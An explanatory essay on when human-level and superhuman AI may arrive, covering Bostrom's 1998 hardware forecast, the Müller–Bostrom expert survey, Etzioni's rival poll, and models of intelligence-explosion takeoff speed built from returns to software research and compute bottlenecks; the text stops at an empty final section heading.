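# When human-level and superhuman AI will arrive, and how far present AI systems can tell us

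## What did Bostrom estimate, and what do the terms mean?

Human-level artificial intelligence is AI that can do what people do with their minds, roughly as well as they do. Researchers have expected it since engineers built the first computers in the 1940s, but they have never agreed on when it will come, and forecasts still differ by decades. The timing matters to governments deciding how soon to regulate, and to anyone planning a career or a pension.

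One of the best-known dates for human-level AI goes back to Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) reported a survey in which AI experts gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by about the middle of this century. He argued that machines far beyond human ability might follow soon after. Some reviewers mistook the survey's date for his own firm prediction. His own opinion was vaguer and put more weight on late dates, while a calculation he had published in the 1990s pointed to a much earlier date.

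### The terms

Forecasters mean different things by "human-level AI", so they have to specify which humans and which tasks they mean if their forecasts are to be checkable. For their survey, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, coined the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Bostrom's book uses the same definition but calls it human-level machine intelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a more common term today, means AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. Every forecaster defines AGI a little differently, so a predicted date means little without that forecaster's definition.

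Bostrom's book defines superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A machine that could do the work of an average accountant, an average translator and most other average workers would count as HLMI, but it would not be superintelligent unless it far outperformed the best people in those jobs. Forecasters call the passage from human level to superintelligence the takeoff. Its speed is a separate question from its date, because HLMI could improve slowly or lead to superintelligence within months, whether it arrives early or late.

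The same people give different dates depending on the threshold. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll of 21 people that Seth Baum and two colleagues ran at a 2009 conference on AGI. The group gave a 50% chance that a machine would pass a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, pass the Turing test (being taken for a person in conversation) by 2040, and do research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045.

A timeline, in this field, is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level. People tend to quote it as a single year, usually the median date, by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the event has happened. The full forecast is a spread of probability over many years, and two very different spreads can share a median. Take two imaginary forecasters:

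| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2040 | 2045 | 2050 |
| Ben | 2030 | 2045 | 2120 |

If a reporter asked them for a year, Ada and Ben would both say 2045. But Ben gives a 10% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2030, which Ada thinks very unlikely. Ada gives only a 10% chance that it still hasn't arrived by the end of 2050, while Ben, who spreads 40% of his probability over the seventy-five years after 2045, gives that almost even odds. Neither expects it in 2045 itself. Ada spreads 80% over ten years, which gives 2045 about 8%, and Ben gives that year about 1% or 2%. If human-level AI arrived in 2032, Ada's forecast would have been badly wrong and Ben's would have been reasonable, even though both had named the same year.

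### Brain power and Moore's law: the 1998 paper

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) outlined a case for superhuman AI "within the first third of the next century", or by about 2033. He defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity and social skills. He based this first estimate on an argument about the brain's computing power, the growth of computing power in machines, and software, rather than on anyone's opinion.

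He started by counting. The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5 × 10³ synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals. Signals cross a synapse about 100 times a second and carry, say, 5 bits each. The product is

10¹¹ × (5 × 10³) × 10² × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

which he gave in round terms as 10¹⁷ operations per second (ops). He treated this as a ceiling, because the brain seems to do much of its work many times over: large pools of neurons often have to fire together before a signal stands out from the noise. For a floor he used a figure from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec had compared the human retina with the computer programs that find edges in a robot's field of view, scaled the result up to the whole brain and got 10¹⁴ ops, a thousand times less than the ceiling.

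The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 managed 1.5 × 10¹² ops. To reach Moravec's figure, machines had to become about 67 times faster, which takes roughly six doublings. Moore's law, the regularity by which computing power has doubled every year or two for decades, turns doublings into dates. Bostrom tried two speeds:

| Estimate of the brain | Doublings needed from 1997 | Date if power doubles every 12 months | Date if it doubles every 18 months |
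|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ ops (Moravec) | about 6 | 2004 | 2008 |
| 10¹⁷ ops (every neuron) | about 17, from the unrounded 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 2015 | 2024 |

These dates are for the world's best supercomputer. Bostrom allowed up to ten more years before AI researchers would have such a machine to experiment on. He also doubted that Moore's law had much predictive power beyond about 2012, and both dates in the lower row are later than that.

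Bostrom acknowledged that software was the weaker half of his case. He offered "a wild guess" that in about fifteen years, or by about 2012, neuroscientists would understand the basic principles of the brain well enough for programmers to copy them. He thought this possible because the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is flexible. When experimenters redirected visual signals into the hearing region of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. If the cortex is mostly a general-purpose learner shaped by experience, programmers need only a few learning rules and a rough plan of the initial wiring, and can then let the machine learn as a child does. This approach would be hopeless if the brain depended on a vast store of inborn, task-specific circuitry.

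Bostrom blamed weak hardware for the stagnation of AI in the 1970s and 1980s, which sceptics could cite against his forecast. He said researchers in those years had used machines of about 10⁶ ops, which he compared to the brainpower of an insect, and had achieved roughly insect-level intelligence. He expected this particular obstacle to disappear as hardware approached human-equivalent power. He also thought human-level AI would soon help build something better, so he estimated that superintelligence would arrive within the first third of the century.

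Bostrom's hardware forecast proved accurate. In a postscript of October 2005 he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ ops, past Moravec's figure and inside the 2004–2008 window. He also wrote there that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. That was consistent with the ten-year lag he had allowed, but it shows that a hardware date alone is a weak guide to when human-level AI will arrive. The date marks a time before which human-level AI would be surprising, and the time needed to develop the software must be added to it. His guess about the software looks less accurate today. He expected little from backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial neural networks, because it seemed to scale badly beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers now train large language models with it, and they built them without the brain science he had allowed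 fifteen years for.

In a further postscript, in March 2008, Bostrom wrote that, all things considered, he gave less than a 50% probability to superintelligence by 2033. Readers have often taken the first third of the century as the date he believed in, but he explained that he had written "the case for" on purpose and that one could also outline a case against. *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, his 2003 article for the journal *Futures*, had argued only that human-level machine intelligence "might well appear within the next half century".

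### The survey of 2012 and 2013

Vincent Müller, a philosopher who taught in Thessaloniki and worked with Bostrom at Oxford, joined him in putting the question to other people. Between November 2012 and May 2013 they sent a short online questionnaire to four groups:

- PT-AI: people who had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most were theorists, and many were critical of large claims for easy progress.
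- AGI: people at two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence in December 2012. Most did technical work, and they shared the conviction that AI research should return to the goal of general intelligence.
- EETN: members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers.
- TOP100: the hundred most-cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft's academic search engine.

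The questionnaire opened with the definition of HLMI. Müller and Bostrom avoided the terms "artificial intelligence", "singularity" and "human-level" because they belonged to particular camps or put people off. They later thought they should have explained "most professions", which could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions that most people work in.

Before giving any dates, respondents selected the research approaches that might contribute most to HLMI, a step intended to make them think about what HLMI would involve. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 47.9%. Artificial neural networks got 39.6% and large-scale datasets 35.5%, and developers have since used both to build today's leading systems. The approaches respondents chose had no relevant correlation with the dates they gave.

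For the dates, respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". They then chose the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of HLMI existing. They could pick any year from 2012 to 5000, or tick "never". Müller and Bostrom's own tables give these results:

| Group | Replies | 10% (median) | 50% (median) | 90% (median) | 50% (mean) |
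|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 2092 |
| AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 2073 |
| EETN | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 2097 |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 2072 |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 2081 |

The combined figure of 2040 is a median of medians. Each respondent named the year by which they gave human-level AI a 50% chance, and half of those years fell before 2040 and half after. The figure is earlier than the medians of three of the four groups because the AGI conferences, whose own median was 2040, supplied 72 of the 170 replies. If the groups had equal weight, the combined figure would be 2047 (the mean of the four medians) or 2049 (the midpoint between the middle two). Müller and Bostrom summarise the result as "2040-2050" in their abstract, which represents it more fairly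 than the single year.

The last column shows a long tail like Ben's in the example. Nobody could choose a year before 2012, but a few people chose years many centuries away, so the mean year for the 50% mark was 2081, 41 years after the median, with a standard deviation of 153 years. Seven people (4.1%) ticked "never" for the 50% mark, and 28 (16.5%) did so for the 90% mark. Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of their averages. If they also left them out of the medians, as the wording suggests, the 90% date of 2075 is somewhat too early as a summary of what all 170 people thought, because "never" is later than any year.

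The opening assumption also matters. If someone gives HLMI a 90% chance of arriving by 2075 on the survey's terms, but also sees a 20% chance that a war or another catastrophe stops research first, her overall probability is about 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Müller and Bostrom did not say whether a deliberate halt to AI research would count as a disruption.

### What Bostrom himself thought in 2014

Bostrom reported these medians in the first chapter of *Superintelligence* but disagreed with them. He thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would arrive after 2100 or never, so his own 90% date must be later than 2100, compared with 2075 in the survey. One of his reasons for expecting later dates was that AI researchers have tended to underestimate how hard it is to make a system work reliably in the real world. But he thought a fast takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence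 was more likely than the respondents did.

Bostrom concluded only that HLMI has a "fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century, and a non-trivial chance of arriving considerably sooner or much later. This is compatible with either a 35% or a 60% chance by 2050. He wrote that small samples, selection biases and above all the unreliability of subjective opinion ruled out any strong conclusion, and he did not offer his own median in place of the survey's 2040.

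A few months after the book came out, Bostrom (2014) wrote more bluntly in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* that he had no "strong opinion" on how long human-level AI would take, contrary to what some of his reviewers seemed to believe. He gave the survey's date for even odds as 2050, the median for both the most-cited authors and the Greek association, and said it "doesn't seem entirely crazy". He added that human-level AI could still come much sooner or very much later.

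### Objections to the survey, and a rival one

The people who answered may not be representative. Those who travel to a conference on artificial general intelligence already take the subject seriously, and they replied at more than twice the rate of the most-cited researchers. The invitation also named Bostrom's forthcoming book, and the members of PT-AI and AGI had attended events organised by Bostrom, his co-author, or both. Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who wrote *What Computers Can't Do* and had been a keynote speaker in Thessaloniki, refused to take part. He said, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," and called the exercise a waste of time. If many of the 69% who did not reply agreed with Dreyfus, the medians for everyone invited would be later.

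Müller and Bostrom tried to check for non-response bias. They picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. The two from TOP100 expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, and the one from PT-AI expected it later. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry about bias but admitted that the sample was too small for a confident judgment. They were right, and because 25 of the 28 still didn't respond, the check does little to answer the objection.

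Müller and Bostrom reprint a 2006 poll that gives some idea of how much forecasts can depend on who is asked. At a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, where the field of AI began, 123 people said when machines would at the earliest simulate "every other aspect of human intelligence" besides learning. Fifty answered more than 50 years and another fifty answered never, so about four in five expected nothing of the kind before 2056. That is much later than the survey's median of 2040, though the two results are not strictly comparable because the poll set a higher bar than HLMI. Within the survey, the choice of group matters less. Without the AGI group, the medians for a 50% chance of HLMI range from 2048 to 2050, so including that group makes the median at most a decade earlier.

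Müller and Bostrom claimed little for their numbers. Their aim, they wrote, was to "gauge the perception" and not to arrive at well-founded predictions.

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then headed the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought the perception itself was wrong. Writing in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016, he objected to the survey's reliance on data collected in Greece, and he reported a survey of his own. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had sent his question to its 193 fellows, researchers whom it honours for long and distinguished work, and 80 of them replied (41%). Etzioni gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence in its 1998 wording and asked when we would achieve it. The fellows had four options:

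| Answer | Share of 80 replies |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni added the last two rows together and concluded that for 92.5% of the fellows superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, replied in the same magazine that November. They pointed out that "more than 25 years" does not mean beyond the foreseeable horizon, and that a person can give that answer and still worry about superintelligence.

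Arithmetic supports them. Twenty-five years from the spring of 2016 is 2041. A fellow who agreed with Müller and Bostrom's respondents would give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, or by 2050 if she agreed with the most-cited authors, and would expect superintelligence some time after that. Allowed only one answer, she would choose "more than 25 years". Two-thirds of Etzioni's fellows chose it, but that answer covers both 2045 and 2300. It also leaves out any chance they gave to an earlier arrival, just as "2045" left out Ben's 10% chance by 2030.

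Etzioni had the better sample, because his fellows were a well-defined group of eminent researchers and a larger share of them replied than of Müller and Bostrom's TOP100. That a quarter of them said "never" is also a real finding. It is hard to reconcile with the 4.1% in Müller and Bostrom's survey who would not name a year for even odds of HLMI, even allowing for Etzioni's higher bar. But his question was less informative, and he might have settled the argument if he had asked the same 80 people for their 10%, 50% and 90% years. Later surveys have asked far larger groups questions of that kind, often with a stricter definition of HLMI.

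### What Bostrom has said since

Bostrom's tone hardly changed for some years. On Gigaom's podcast *Voices in AI* in 2017, he said that human-level AI was probably still a while off and that there was "considerable uncertainty as to the time scales".

Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, quotes Bostrom as telling the *London Standard*, "It's all happening now." He was impressed by the speed of the past several years, and the world seemed to him to be "on the track towards" AGI. In Watson's *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années*, an interview with a Swiss news site, he said that some systems already come close to a human level, communicate in very natural language and grasp human concepts. Compared with "a while" in 2017, these remarks surely mean that his expectations have moved earlier. They don't show how much earlier,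 since being on the track towards AGI is compatible with its arrival in three years or in thirty, and neither remark includes a probability.

In his 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks when people should launch superintelligence, rather than forecasting when they will be able to. According to IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans*, he weighs the risk of catastrophe against the lives that medical advances could save, mainly from the standpoint of people already alive. In his models, the best time to launch depends on how dangerous the technology is at the start, how fast safety research reduces the danger and how large the benefits of success would be. Under some assumptions, the best course is to approach AGI quickly and then temporarily delay full deployment.

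## Why might superintelligence follow soon after human-level AI?

A machine that equalled people at every kind of thinking would also equal them at designing AI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good described how machines that design machines could lead to what he called an intelligence explosion. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

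Good's argument doesn't specify how much better each machine would be than the last. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the next successor is 5% better than that, the one after is 2.5% better, and so on. The machines would keep improving, but none would ever be more than about 21% better than the first. An explosion requires gains that don't shrink like this from one generation to the next and don't take ever longer to find. In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom tried to work out under what conditions that would happen, starting from a machine with human-level ability.

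### Slow, moderate and fast takeoff

Bostrom's takeoff begins when a machine matches an ordinary adult in general intellectual ability. It ends at what he called strong superintelligence, far beyond the combined intellect of present-day humanity. That is a higher bar than superintelligence in his general sense. He sorted takeoffs by how long they last:

| Takeoff | Duration | What people could do in the meantime |
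|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try out policies in turn, train experts, negotiate treaties |
| Moderate | Months or years | Respond with the institutions they already have |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Rely on preparations they made beforehand |

He admitted that a fast or moderate takeoff had no precedent, since even the Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries. He still thought a slow takeoff was unlikely, though he could not rule it out.

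The experts in his survey with Müller were more cautious. Their median answers gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance within thirty. That implies a chance of about 65% that it arrives between two and thirty years after human-level AI, and 25% that it arrives later or never.

### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom's case for a quicker takeoff rests on a simple relation:

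rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, so when it is higher, the same effort achieves less. The relation between these two quantities and the rate of improvement is true by definition, so we can't use it to predict anything without assumptions about how the two will change as machines get smarter.

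Bostrom expected optimization power, the effort applied to improving a system, to grow in two phases. At first most of the effort comes from people, who add money and staff once a machine near human level looks promising. Later the system reaches the crossover, after which it does most of the work of improving itself, and each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next.

There is less evidence than one might expect that more money and staff speed up progress. *Superintelligence 6*, a post that introduced the chapter to an online reading group, discusses renewable energy. Government funding for it rose steeply around 1980 after an oil crisis, but several measures of progress in the technology showed little response. The post offers this as a single quick example, and the example concerns only the first phase.

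As for recalcitrance, Bostrom gave several reasons why it might be low, or even fall, around human level:

- Programmers may lack one last insight, and when they find it the machine may jump from well below human ability to well above it.
- A machine with a ten-year-old's understanding and a computer's reading speed could get through the Library of Congress in a few weeks.
- Once the software exists, its owner can buy more computers and run more copies, or run them faster.

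He called unused reserves of the second and third kind overhangs. Developers have largely used up the reserve of unread text. A commenter on the reading-group post wondered why a machine wouldn't have read most of the internet before reaching human level, and developers have indeed trained much weaker systems on that text.

AI developers still have a hardware reserve that could run many copies of a model, because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated that a company with enough computers to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies on them. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that if AI reached expert level at research and cost no more to run than it does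 today, one leading developer could already sustain the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ.

The proviso about cost matters because, as Eth and Davidson point out, the first systems to match human experts may need thousands of seconds of computing to produce what an expert thinks of in one second. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, at least until somebody made them more efficient.

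### The mathematics of a takeoff

Suppose a machine does all the work of improving itself, and its effort, or optimization power, is cI, where I is its intelligence and c is a constant. I₀ is its intelligence at the start, and t is the time since then.

If recalcitrance stays at a constant value k, then

dI/dt = cI/k, so I = I₀e^(ct/k)

This is exponential growth, in which intelligence doubles at fixed intervals, like money at compound interest.

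If recalcitrance falls as intelligence grows, and equals k/I, then

dI/dt = cI²/k, so I = I₀ / (1 − cI₀t/k)

Here the denominator reaches zero at t = k/(cI₀), so the formula gives infinite intelligence at that time. A real machine would run into physical limits first, as Bostrom noted.

If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, and equals kI, the machine's growing ability and the growing difficulty cancel out:

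dI/dt = c/k, so I = I₀ + ct/k

The machine then gains the same amount every year, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

To put numbers in, let human level be I₀ = 1 and let k/c be two years:

| Recalcitrance | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | A thousand times human level after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls (k/I) | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | just under 2 years |
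| Constant (k) | 16.6 months | 16.6 months | 16.6 months | 13.8 years |
| Rises (kI) | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | 1,998 years |

All three machines improve at the same rate on the first day. After a year they have reached 2, 1.65 and 1.5, and a rough measurement might not be enough to distinguish them. After two years the first has gone to infinity, while the third has only just doubled its starting level.

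Bostrom's worked example belongs with the top row. He supposed that people, working with roughly constant effort, had been doubling a system's power every 18 months, about the pace of Moore's law combined with software advances. For constant effort to produce doublings at a steady rate, recalcitrance must fall as 1/I. At the crossover, the machine contributes as much effort as everyone else combined, doubling the total. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the machine becomes a thousand times more capable just under 18 months after the crossover.

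He offered this only as an illustration, but constant effort is a very generous assumption, because it means that the hundredth doubling takes no more research than the first. Chan and colleagues cite economic research on computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, which found that a steady rate of progress in each field has required more and more researchers as the easy discoveries ran out. A realistic model has to allow for such diminishing returns, and the later literature is largely about how strong they are.

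### How much does each doubling cost?

Eth and Davidson answer with a simple model in which AI has taken over all research on AI software and the stock of computers is fixed. At first, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same computers can then run two AI researchers.

Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The second doubling needs 6 papers, which two researchers write in 3 months. The third needs 18, which four researchers write in 4.5 months. The number of papers needed grows faster than the number of researchers, so progress keeps slowing.

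Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The second needs 3 papers and takes 1.5 months, and the third needs 4.5 papers and takes a little over 1.1 months. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the previous one, so the intervals add up to 8 months, at which point the model, like Bostrom's formula, gives infinity.

The dividing line is a factor of two, since the workforce doubles each time. Researchers measure the returns to software research with a number called r, which is how many times software capability doubles when cumulative research doubles. If r is above 1, progress accelerates. At exactly 1 it continues at a steady exponential rate, and below 1 it slows down. The fizzle in the example has an r of about 0.6 and the explosion an r of about 1.7.

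Bostrom's equation can be restated in terms of r. If recalcitrance is constant, r = 1, because each doubling of intelligence takes twice as much work as the last. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, r = 0.5. The falling recalcitrance in his worked example would require an infinite r, which nobody has proposed, but any r that stays above 1 will eventually produce an intelligence explosion.

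### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does any research at all, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of people working on it has grown. Eth and Davidson used this method across several areas of software. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made separate estimates for language models and computer vision, and Erdil and colleagues did so for computer chess in 2024. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, went on to ask how far an explosion would go. The newest estimate comes from Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a research institute for AI policy. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects most of the others:

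| Source | Central estimate of r | Range | Drawn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | none | 1 to 4 | several areas of software |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | computer vision |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | language models |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | computer vision |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | mainly the cost of running language models |

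Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one range is entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models is the highest central estimate in the table, but they think the debate rests on weak data and badly specified models, and they want experiments to settle it. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that their best evidence, on image recognition, measures how efficiently people can train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently a company can run one.

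Tadepalli's deeper objection to a single r is that it makes only the total quantity of research count, so enough weak researchers could replace any strong one. He finds it implausible that any number of first-year computing students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. His model therefore has two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work it can do with a given amount of computing power.

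An explosion needs a return above 1 on both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost at once, and progress is then limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks, and the total supply of automated labour doesn't grow. Tadepalli puts the return on capability at 3.45, well above 1. The return on efficiency, the 1.07 in the table, is barely above 1. He gets it by dividing the yearly growth in efficiency (0.92 on a logarithmic scale, or about 2.5-fold) by the growth in research staff (0.86, or about 2.4-fold).

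When he ran the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the published ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from the past. Better data would help most on efficiency progress, where estimates differ by a factor of ten between sources. Knowing the true figure would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than everything else in the model put together.

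### What would a given r mean in months?

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but the amount of progress in the first year also depends on the starting speed. Eth and Davidson suppose that software capability doubles in one month when AI first takes over all the research. With an r of 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They compare this, very roughly, with the current yearly improvement in leading systems, which also comes from better hardware and bigger budgets. With an r of 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and if this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would occur in under three months.

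So even a fizzle could take AI far past human level before progress slowed. Whether superintelligence would come within a year or two may depend more on the first few doublings than on whether r is slightly above or below 1.

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, which range from about 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Davidson and Houlden give a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. In Bostrom's terms these are mostly moderate takeoffs, and none of them requires a machine to transform itself within days.

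### Could one project outrun the world?

Robin Hanson, an economist, has long disputed the idea of a local takeoff, in which a single project improves itself so fast that it overtakes everyone else. He debated it at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who defended the idea, and returned to it in a review of Bostrom's book. He doubts that one project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world. He has also asked why the argument doesn't apply to other tools that help people make better tools. For example, Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer, hoped to build a set of computer tools that would rapidly improve itself.

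*Superintelligence 6* illustrates the difficulty by supposing that Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. If Google's employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives about 0.05% sooner. This feedback hardly matters, but it would if Google's products did nearly everything that its employees do, because a 10% improvement would then make the company almost 10% more productive.

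That is also the best reply to Hanson. Most tools help with only a small part of making tools, so their feedback stays weak. AI is unusual because it could take over a growing share of AI research, and eventually nearly all of it. A project that wanted to improve its software would also need to outproduce only the other people working on the most advanced AI, rather than the world economy, and the leading companies have only thousands of these people.

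But Hanson's objection does apply to the stronger claim that one project would leave all the others behind. Several companies could automate their research at about the same time, and rivals could copy one another's discoveries. Yudkowsky treats local and distributed explosions as separate cases in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. A distributed explosion would bring superintelligence just as soon, but power would be less concentrated.

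### Would there be a jump at human level?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a different case for gradual change in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Before anyone builds an AI that can do some valuable job, he argued, somebody will probably have built one that does it slightly worse, and people will already be using it. Nearly human-level AI would therefore have changed the world before human-level AI arrived. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

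Even the "slow" scenario, in which the world economy doubles in four years, would be unprecedented. At 3% annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years. Christiano disagreed with Bostrom mainly about what happens before human-level AI. He expected the acceleration to begin earlier and build up visibly.

Those who expect a sudden jump can reply that some abilities are of little use until they are nearly complete. Bostrom imagined an AI with two subsystems, one that uses specialised techniques and one that reasons generally. As long as the specialised subsystem gives better answers, improvements in the general one have no visible effect. Once the general subsystem overtakes it, the whole system suddenly starts to improve at the general subsystem's pace. Bostrom also quoted Yudkowsky's remark that people see a vast gap between a village idiot and Einstein, though the two are almost the same on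 a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees. An AI improving at a steady rate could cross that gap in a month.

These two reasons explain how a jump could happen, but neither shows that one is likely. The reading-group commenter's question about unread text applies to overhangs in general, because developers have strong incentives to use cheap computers, data and algorithms long before their systems reach human level. Christiano seems to have the stronger argument here, since companies already use AI for parts of their own research while it still falls short of their best researchers at other parts, roughly as he expected.

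### Research also needs computers and time

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use computing power. If a company had a million automated researchers but the same computers as before, many of the researchers might have to wait to run their tests.

How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express it through the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is high when a laboratory can easily make up for a shortage of computing power with more thought. A standard economic formula shows how sharply the answer depends on σ. Let C be computing power and L research labour, with equal weights:

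research output = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Set both to 1, keep C fixed and multiply L by a thousand. If σ is 2, research output rises about 266-fold. If σ is 0.5, it doesn't even double, and no number of extra researchers could make it do so. (At σ = 1 the formula takes a limiting form, which gives a 32-fold rise.)

Whitfill and Wu conclude that a software-only explosion looks possible if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, one could happen only if each advance made the next so much easier that a fixed team of human researchers would be enough to cause an explosion, and no such explosion has happened. So an explosion could be impossible even if all the estimates of r in the table are right. Tadepalli says that his model leaves out this bottleneck.

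The evidence does not yet settle σ, which measures how easily AI labour can substitute for computing power in research. Tadepalli notes that Whitfill and Wu's estimates run from almost no substitution to easy substitution. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data rule out a software-only explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They might have to, because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. But researchers can already predict the behaviour of large models from small ones to some extent, and may learn to do it better. Eth and Davidson add that better algorithms have reduced the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of computers can run more experiments every year. The objection that computing power will limit progress still seems the most serious one, because if σ is low, no amount of AI labour can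 make up for a shortage of computing power.

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, objected that faster thinking wouldn't speed up progress very much, since slower processes would soon hold it back. In AI, the obvious slow process is training, which can now take three months or more. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could repeatedly improve an existing model instead of training a new one, or train more efficiently, but don't know how much either would help. If each big advance needed a new training run lasting months, that would rule out a takeoff within days, but not one within a year or two.

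### Why the date and the speed are separate questions

Bostrom's equation doesn't specify when a takeoff begins, and an estimate of r doesn't measure how far present systems are from doing research on their own.

The arrival date of human-level AI and the speed of takeoff are still linked, because some of the same facts affect both. Suppose that human-level AI still hasn't arrived in 2060. If the delay happened because AI research kept getting harder, r is probably low and takeoff would be slow too. If researchers were instead missing one idea, they would have decades of additional computers by the time someone found it. They could immediately run enormous numbers of copies of the AI, and takeoff might be much faster than if human-level AI had arrived in 2030. A late arrival therefore suggests a slow takeoff only if the reason for the delay is also a reason to expect slow progress afterwards.

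The feedback loop could also make human-level AI itself arrive sooner. Chan and colleagues think that companies may automate AI research before most other work, since it is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success and is the work that AI companies know best. An AI that could do this research but couldn't teach a class or manage a building site would fall short of HLMI as Bostrom defined it, yet it could start the loop, which would speed up progress towards human-level AI. Forecasters who agree about today's systems can still disagree about r, and those who think it is higher should expect human-level AI sooner and a shorter wait for superintelligence after it.

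## What dates do experts and forecasters give now?

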